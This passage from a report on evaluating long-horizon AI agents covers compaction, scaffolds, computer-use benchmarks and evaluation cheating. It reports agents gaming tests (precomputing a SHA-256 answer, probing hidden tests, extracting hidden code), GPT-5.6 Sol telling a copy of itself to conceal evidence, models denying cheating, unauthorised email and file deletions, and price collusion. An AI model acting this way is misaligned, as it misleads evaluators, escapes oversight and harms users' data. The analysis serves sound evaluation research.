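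The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, except for one scaffold bug that the researchers had to fix. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and settled for negative results that the evidence could not support. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five.

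AI reviewers criticized both agents' work throughout. The agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, the agent instead spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its research had many of the same faults.

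### Poor judgement or poor measurement

Some of these failures don't depend on the graders' taste. Epoch AI measured its 15%, a hidden scorer exposed the gaps in the Qwen agent's reconstruction, and both rejected papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The strongest evidence of poor judgement is that the agents in the shadow evaluations had been told what was wrong and had the time and money to address it.

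The expert verdicts need more caution. Reviewers often disagree about research. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such disagreement is less likely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6, but the reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. The AI reviewers' agreement with the experts is also hard to interpret, because neither agent produced a good paper that the AI reviewers might have wrongly rejected.

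METR found that no evaluation design was useful. Like a pass mark that nobody reaches, this result doesn't separate a design that needed one more day's work from a hopeless one, so it gives little idea of how much the models must improve or whether the next model is closer to producing a useful one.

Neither the shadow evaluations nor Epoch AI's test shows how other people would have done under the same limits. The original authors spent months on their papers, and the training method in Epoch AI's test had already worked, so the comparison leaves out all the human projects that found nothing. Many competent researchers might also fail to invent a comparable method on demand. The tests therefore show that these agents made identifiable errors of judgement, but not how much worse they did than people would have. To measure that, an evaluator could give several researchers and several agents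 the same question, budget and six days, and have experts score all the papers on a scale without knowing who wrote them.

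## Experiments on memory and computer use

An agent that works for six days, as those in the shadow evaluations did, produces far more text than its model can take in at once. Its scaffold has to drop or shorten most of that text without losing information the agent still needs. If the agent operates programs through a screen, the scaffold must also turn the model's replies into clicks and keystrokes. Researchers have tried to measure how much these scaffold functions matter by changing them while keeping the model fixed.

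### Working past the context window

Most scaffolds compact the earlier history into a summary. An agent can also write notes to files and read them later. With retrieval, software stores old messages or documents outside the context window and searches them for passages relevant to the current step. A scaffold can also store the task state, a record of what the task requires, what is finished and what remains. Many systems combine several of these methods.

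*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes an agent that used files as its memory for ten days while it reproduced a published machine-learning result. A timer started the main agent 211 times. Each time, it read its files, applied rules written earlier in the project, chose the next step and updated the files before stopping. It lost its context 47 times and resumed from the files each time. A person checked in about once a day, and the agent escalated 25 questions. This was a single run without a comparison run, so it shows that an agent can keep working after losing its context dozens of times, but not how much the files helped.

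A larger context window would postpone these resets, but models also become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%. The timing of compaction also matters. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), some scaffolds wait until the window is nearly full, by which time the model may have worked from stale or wrong text for many steps. Others compact at fixed intervals, which can interrupt a subtask and delete information the model is about to use.

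### How a summary loses an instruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, followed an instruction through one compaction cycle. They gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. The user asked it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". One session went like this:

1. The agent read emails and suggested deletions without deleting anything, until its history passed 100,000 tokens.
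2. The scaffold had a model summarise the history.
3. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and left out the instruction to wait.
4. The scaffold replaced the history with the summary.
5. The user told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails.

Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Unauthorised deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost it (37%) and in two of the 25 that had kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, using the same summaries, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains many of the deletions but not all, perhaps because some summaries also misstated a request for suggestions as an order to delete. The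 100 sessions are not independent tests, because they came from 20 random seeds, each run with five wordings of "continue".

The same researchers then inserted 15 constraints into long histories and tested several ways of shortening the histories. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 7% to 98%, depending on the type of session. Far more constraints survived when the histories were shorter. In one set of tool-using sessions, up to about 90% survived in 10,000-token histories, even though the summaries were about as long as those of histories ten times longer.

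Repeated compaction makes the problem worse because each summary draws on the previous one. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. The instructions include three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the model had explicit instructions from the scaffold to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain the cheating.

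In 44 coding sessions with real users, Salle and colleagues found better retention than those figures suggest, with 81% of 269 constraints surviving the next summary. Summaries lost only 6% of the constraints that described what to build, but about 36% of those that said how to work or what to leave alone. An agent that forgets a requested feature may find traces of it in the code, but an instruction not to touch a folder usually exists only in the conversation.

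Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced this loss by adding a component that copies constraints from the history into a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. They did not change the model or how it wrote summaries, and more than 90% of the constraints survived in all three of their test settings.

### What compaction does to the score

Losing a rule may not lower an agent's score, so the effect on performance needs a separate test. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run partway through and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with only as many further actions as the successful run had used. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best summariser,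 Claude Opus 5.

The damage depended on where the agent's progress was stored. The table gives success rates averaged over the twelve summarisers. In the last column, the agent continued from the half-finished code with neither a summary nor the history.

| Point of interruption | Web search | Coding | Coding, no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% of the run | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
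| 75% of the run | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so a later interruption puts more of them at risk, whereas a coding agent's work is already in the files. The summary did not help early in a coding run, but later it added about 14 percentage points, probably because by then it could list which fixes had failed and what remained to be done.

Salle and colleagues found much less damage in longer runs. They kept the scaffold fixed and varied the threshold that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, compared with about one or two at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce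 machine-learning papers.

They also compared compaction methods at the lowest setting. None clearly beat the default, in which the working model summarises its own history, and some were worse for particular models on PaperBench.

| Change to the default | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model writes the summary | no clear change | 0.59 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.18 |
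| The scaffold removes earlier reasoning first | no clear change | 0.59 to 0.43 | no clear change |
| The scaffold also saves the full history to a file | no clear change | no clear change | 0.38 to 0.24 |

Each of these scores comes from at most six runs, two for each of three papers, so only large effects would be visible. Still, the results suggest that a memory method that suits one model may not suit others.

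These two studies can both be right. The agents in *CompAct-Bench* had no spare actions, so looking something up again could make them fail the task, while those in the longer runs had hours to reread their own files. The *CompAct-Bench* coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, which would fit in any current model's context window, so the benchmark's results describe severe compression rather than everyday use. Compaction seems to hurt current models' performance only a little when their work is on disk and they have time to consult it, and much more when the evidence exists only in the conversation. AISI's 50-million-token tests relied on compaction too, so their scores partly reflect how well each model writes and uses summaries.

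### Keeping the task record outside the agent

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves the task record out of the working agent's context. The scaffold gives one model three roles. A manager keeps a list of requirements, results and established facts, but cannot operate the computer. It assigns one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the computer without changing anything, and the manager marks the subtask complete only if the auditor finds evidence that it is.

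In one task, an agent had to collect evidence about a video call, partly with Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic. A dialog box stopped responding. In the ordinary scaffold, the agent noticed this but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. In the new scaffold, the manager recorded the failure and the missing evidence, later executors worked directly on getting that evidence, and the score rose to 0.92.

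The researchers tested the scaffold on Terminal-Bench and on two benchmarks of screen-based work, WeaveBench and OSWorld 2.0.

| Benchmark | Model | Comparison scaffold | LongHorizon-Harness | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
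| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | – |

The first two comparisons are the fairest, because Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code ran the agent both times and the new scaffold was an extra layer on top. On OSWorld 2.0, the new scaffold could also send work to the command line, so the agent's tools changed along with its memory. The gain for Opus in the last row is only five tasks.

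Extra computation may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81 while its token use fell by a third. The effect of better memory is harder to isolate because the researchers introduced the task record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, and an auditor that catches unfinished work would help even an agent that forgot nothing.

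### When experience misleads

Giving an agent more memory can also lower its score. Li, Yang and colleagues, who restarted research agents without their histories, tested whether experience from one task helps with another. Each model wrote down lessons from its best run on a source task, then attempted new tasks with access to those lessons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.017.

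The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose tasks where the models' earlier runs had left room for improvement, then used those same runs as the baseline. Some of the low scores were presumably bad luck, and a second attempt would have improved on them even without any lessons.

In one failure, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned that caching, or storing results for reuse, could speed up a program. It spent six rounds applying this to a task in which nearly every input was new, so the cache only slowed the program down. In another, Gemini had taken a way of fooling the test as a general lesson. Asked to speed up a standard calculation called SHA-256, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. The calculation was no faster, but Gemini's best score rose by 0.62, which an evaluator who looked only at scores would have counted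 as the memory system's biggest success.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions over a very long run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest, and deals with late deliveries. Each model's score is its average final balance over five runs.

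*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens, but the model sees at most 69,000 tokens at a time, about a thousandth of what it writes over the year. It depends on notes and reminders for the rest.

In an early run of the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up a cybercrime and emailed the FBI as profits fell, according to *Autonomous Organizations*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the founders of Andon Labs, which created the test. Models of that period could handle the individual jobs but often lost track of what they were doing over thousands of steps.

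The latest results come from a competitive version of the test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year without such rivals. The best agents now make money, but apparently much less than they could. The $11,182 isn't comparable with scores from the solo test, because competition and price-fixing both affect it. It's also impossible to tell from a balance whether an agent forgot a delivery or set a poor price.

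### Acting through a screen

A computer-use agent operates programs as a person does. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, scrolling or typing text. The scaffold carries out the action, waits for the screen to change and sends another screenshot. Renaming a file this way can take several clicks, each with its own screenshot, while a command-line agent needs one short command. The screenshots also fill the context window quickly.

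The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on a working Linux computer. Each task starts with particular files and programs in place, and when the agent stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the required state. Epoch AI found that about a third of the tasks involve several programs and that most resemble real work, though they use free programs such as LibreOffice instead of Microsoft Office.

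*OSWorld* (2024) reported that people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best model 12.24%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents exceeded 85% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, by July 2026. But the median human time is 112 seconds, so a high score means that agents are good at tasks that take people about two minutes.

A high score on OSWorld may not mean that a model is good at using a screen. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model only a command line on OSWorld, with no view of the screen. It did about as well as the same model working from screenshots and took half as many steps.

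Some of OSWorld's successors are broader, but their tasks are not much longer. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers Windows, Linux, macOS and phones, has tasks that take people an average of 201 seconds. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), by contrast, uses office tasks that take about two hours, and notes that the tasks in most earlier office benchmarks take only a few minutes.

### From two minutes to an hour and a half

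XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 whole jobs. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guide to the company's rules, matching receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, and finding employee details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. An AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

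The evaluators check the final state of the computer against an average of 27 requirements per task. Ordinary code does most of the checking, and an AI judge contributes about 12% of the total score. Two people completed every task beforehand to make sure the instructions and scoring worked.

In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement on 20.6% of tasks, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 did so on 13.0%, at about $25 per task. Their average partial scores were closer, at 54.8% and 49.5%, so both agents did a lot of useful work on tasks they failed to finish.

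Success rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. The 108 tasks were split into small groups by length, so only the overall decline is reliable. GPT-5.5's score hardly changed when its limit rose from 150 steps to 500, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain its low score. The researchers found few problems with basic clicking or coding. The agents dropped stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors or repairing them.

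### Combining the screen and the command line

Many agents now have both a screen and a command line, and WeaveBench tests whether they can combine them. In one of its 114 tasks, a dashboard shows a spike in failed requests to a website. The agent has to spot the problem on the screen, correct the web server's settings by editing a file, and return to the dashboard to confirm that the errors have stopped. In the best runs, agents made a median of 76 tool calls and switched between the two interfaces 16 times.

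An AI judge inspects the files, screenshots and record of actions, and gives no credit if it finds faked evidence. The best combination in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 41.2% of tasks. No model passed more than 1.8% with only the screen, or more than 3.5% with only the command line. These low scores mostly confirm that the tasks work as intended, since Li, Zhou and colleagues accepted only tasks that need both interfaces. The scores don't show how often ordinary office work needs both.

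Ma and colleagues later reached 80.7% with Qwen 3.7-Plus, but this score is not comparable with the original results because their agents had full administrator rights, while those in the original tests used an ordinary account. Even in plain Claude Code, Qwen scored 51.8% under these conditions, more than Opus 4.7's 41.2%, although it did far worse than Opus on OSWorld 2.0. The difference in permissions, or something else in the setup, probably accounts for part of Qwen's lead.

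### How far computer use trails software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared computer use with programming and other domains by estimating time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Their horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind.

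Poor mouse control was one possible reason, since the OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which they could read the page as text, so clicking was probably not the whole problem.

The computer-use estimates were rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success fell with task length as it did on METR's own tasks, with *b* in the logistic curve at about 0.6. It also divided the human times by 0.7236, the share of tasks that people completed, to allow for human failures. The same approach gives a rough update for 2026 if every task counts as having the median length:

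| Test | Median human time | Best success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, July 2026 | 2.6 minutes (adjusted) | 85% | 19 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 96 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |

In the first row, a success rate of 85% has a logit of 1.73. Dividing that by 0.6 puts the horizon 2.9 doublings above 2.6 minutes. In the second row, 20.6% has a logit of −1.35, and the same division puts the horizon about 2.2 doublings below 96 minutes.

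The close agreement is partly luck. OSWorld 2.0 requires every detail to be right, and a 20-minute horizon would imply better results on its shorter tasks than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 achieved. But if 20 minutes is right as an order-of-magnitude estimate, it is about ten times the computer-use horizon of early 2025. METR's software horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, or 36 times as long. Computer use has improved quickly, but there is little sign that it has caught up with software.

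### Model or scaffold

The WeaveBench results also show why it is hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran two models in each other's usual scaffolds, with the same screen-control tools.

| Pass rate | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

Opus leads GPT-5.5 by only 2 points when averaged over both scaffolds, and Claude Code leads Codex by only 4 when averaged over both models. But the models scored about 24 points higher, on average, in their own company's scaffold than in the other's. Most of the variation comes from how well a model and scaffold fit together, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the score. Someone who tested both models only in Claude Code would conclude that Opus was almost three times as good as GPT-5.5, and someone who used only Codex would conclude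 the reverse.

The fit between model and scaffold matters much less in other settings. When Li, Yang and colleagues tried three models in different coding scaffolds on their 36 research tasks, each model's best score out of three runs changed by at most 0.035 and the ranking stayed the same. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average rose by 0.055 in its own scaffold, mainly because its runs became more consistent. Established scaffolds for ordinary coding may be similar enough to be nearly interchangeable, while work that combines a graphical interface with a command line exposes differences in the tool behavior each model relies on.

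Developers also train models to suit particular features of a scaffold. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to write summaries and continue from them. It then solved 66.4% of SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 points more than the version without this training did with compaction, and gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Evaluators who tested both versions in the same scaffold would attribute the gain to the model, although part of what it had learned was how to work with compaction.

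A single common scaffold therefore favours models trained in similar setups. METR instead chooses a scaffold for each model, which gives a better estimate of what the model can do in a suitable setup. But when a new model has a longer time horizon, part of the increase may come from a better match between model and scaffold. Evaluators could check this by running both models in both scaffolds, at about twice the cost.

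## Cheating and the choice of scoring method

A model's horizon can also grow because the model passes more tasks by cheating. Most automatic scorers check only the final state of the environment. If the invoicing program prints the right total for every test invoice, the scorer records a pass, even if the agent found the expected totals and copied them into the program instead of fixing the rounding.

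Cheating is harder to control on long tasks, partly because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. If an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking a forbidden shortcut at each action, it will take at least one in about 6% of 60-action runs and 63% of 1,000-action runs. The real chance probably varies, since a stuck agent has more reason to look for a way around the problem. Long tasks also tend to involve more files and programs, so designers have more loopholes to close and reviewers have more to read.

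### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, its basic scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

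The estimate depended on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR puts the doubling time of horizons at 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, the best models would need about 20 months to improve that much.

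An invented example shows how each rule biases the result. An agent makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It passes eight honestly, fails six honestly, and passes the other six by cheating. The horizons below assume that *b*, the steepness of METR's logistic curve, is 0.6.

| Treatment of the six runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 hours |
| Drop the runs | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 hours |
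| Count as success | 14 of 20 (70%) | 21 hours |

Counting the six runs as failures probably makes the five-hour estimate too low, because the agent might have succeeded in some of them without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. A task's human time is how long the intended work takes, and getting around the test may be much easier.

Dropping the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have passed them at the same rate as its honest runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would have been failures, and the 11-hour estimate is too high.

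For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. Counting cheating as success pushed the estimate far beyond the range the suite can measure. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not endorse the 11.3 hours or either of the other figures, because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, the standard rule would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best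 models of the time. This conclusion is less independent than one based on METR's own measurement, because OpenAI supplied the scores. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

The 11.3-hour figure can still be useful to a buyer who would reject cheated work, because it reflects what the agent delivered. Someone assessing danger needs to know what the agent could do if it worked honestly. The most direct way to find out is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. Either change would alter the test, so the evaluator would also have to rerun earlier models to keep the results comparable.

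### How evaluators look for cheating

All three of METR's estimates depend on finding the cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, built a similar AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations.

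Human review of flagged runs removes false alarms but misses any cheating that wasn't flagged. Suppose an agent passes 600 runs, 60 of them by cheating. The software flags 48 of the 60, along with 30 honest runs. Reviewers clear the honest runs, but the 12 cheated runs the software missed still count as passes. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers would have to read some unflagged runs too. A random sample of 100 would contain only two or three of the 12 on average, so the estimate would be imprecise. In the results NIST published, people confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed others and that the figures count only what it detected.

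Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

A model's written reasoning can reveal more, and METR had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also credits OpenAI with not training the model on how its reasoning looked, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. Even so, OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model instructed another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

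Reviewers who examine suspicious results also find broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from the histories of software projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, with five engineers on each task, the total was 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

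Some of the faulty tests rejected good work because they required details the instructions never mentioned. Others passed incomplete work because they barely checked the requested feature. The first kind of error lowers scores and the second raises them, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%.

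### Comparing how often models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

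| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between 4% and 63% is much too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can't reliably rank it against models with similar rates.

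An average over 25 scenarios can also hide how cheating is distributed across them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would want to avoid the first model. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps, but it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

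Gray Swan also counts more kinds of behaviour as cheating than METR, which counts only those that improve a model's results. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts this as cheating even if it doesn't improve the agent's test score. The tracker's rates are therefore not comparable with METR's, and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% does not show how much OpenAI has reduced cheating since GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring that would require running both models on the same scenarios.

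Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker is good evidence that some current models cheat far more readily than others in these scenarios. It does not show how much cheating has inflated any model's score on another benchmark.

### When experts review code that passed

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its work may pass every test and still be unusable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with expert judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, in a basic scaffold, then ran the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. The agent had not seen these tests.

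The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). This is close to the 43% that its logistic curve from METR's time-horizon suite predicts for 1.3-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the times for these tasks come from maintainers, while the suite's come mainly from slower contractors.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions, each for a different job, and found none that a maintainer could accept without further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. One of the four did not do the job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four, about a third of the time the original jobs took, so the agent's work could still have been useful.

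Four solutions are too few to estimate reliably how often passing work is acceptable. If each had an even chance of acceptance, a reviewer would still reject all four about 6% of the time. METR's staff also did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation.

A larger study corrected some of these weaknesses. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked whether they would accept each of 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems; 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already accepted, and METR did not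 tell them who had written each change.

The models' success rates fell by an average of 35 percentage points when a change needed a maintainer's approval as well as passing the tests. After METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, the drop was 24 points. Based on the adjusted figures, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

### How far to trust the reviewers

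Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had already accepted all of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% acceptance therefore has an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good work equally often whether a person or an AI wrote it. It raises the models' scores too much if some of the older human changes fall short of current standards, and may raise them too little if maintainers recognised some changes as ones their projects had accepted.

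The 68% is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 human changes. Its 95% interval is roughly 55–81%, so the model with 34% acceptance could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

METR's second way of scoring the reviews makes it unlikely that inconsistent reviewers explain the whole gap. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there, so most of the disagreement about human work was over small remaining fixes. When METR applied that lower threshold to the models, their adjusted scores were still about half their scores from the tests alone.

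Reviewers may also apply standards that were not in the task description. Someone who asks only for a bug fix has not told the agent the project's naming conventions or how much explanation to include. METR partly accounted for this by deleting leftover debugging files and asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, but maintainers could still reject a change for its style. The agents also had only one attempt each, while a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these problems, so it does not treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do.

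This defence does not cover changes that failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests but did not work properly, according to the maintainers. Later Anthropic models improved in ways that the tests did not fully measure. On many problems where earlier models had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

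The maintainers' approval rate also rose more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this is weak. Among only the models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. Epoch AI has since graded current models by hand on tasks from its own work.

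## Timed cyber challenges and simulated networks

Hacking is convenient to score because reviewers should agree on whether an agent got into a locked computer, while two maintainers may disagree about whether code is good enough. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the designers hide a short text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the agent passes if it gets in and reports the flag. AISI uses a suite of these challenges, which it calls narrow tasks, to measure autonomous cyber capability. It also uses cyber ranges, which simulate an attack on a whole network. The two kinds of test can give quite different impressions of the same model's capability.

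### A time horizon for hacking

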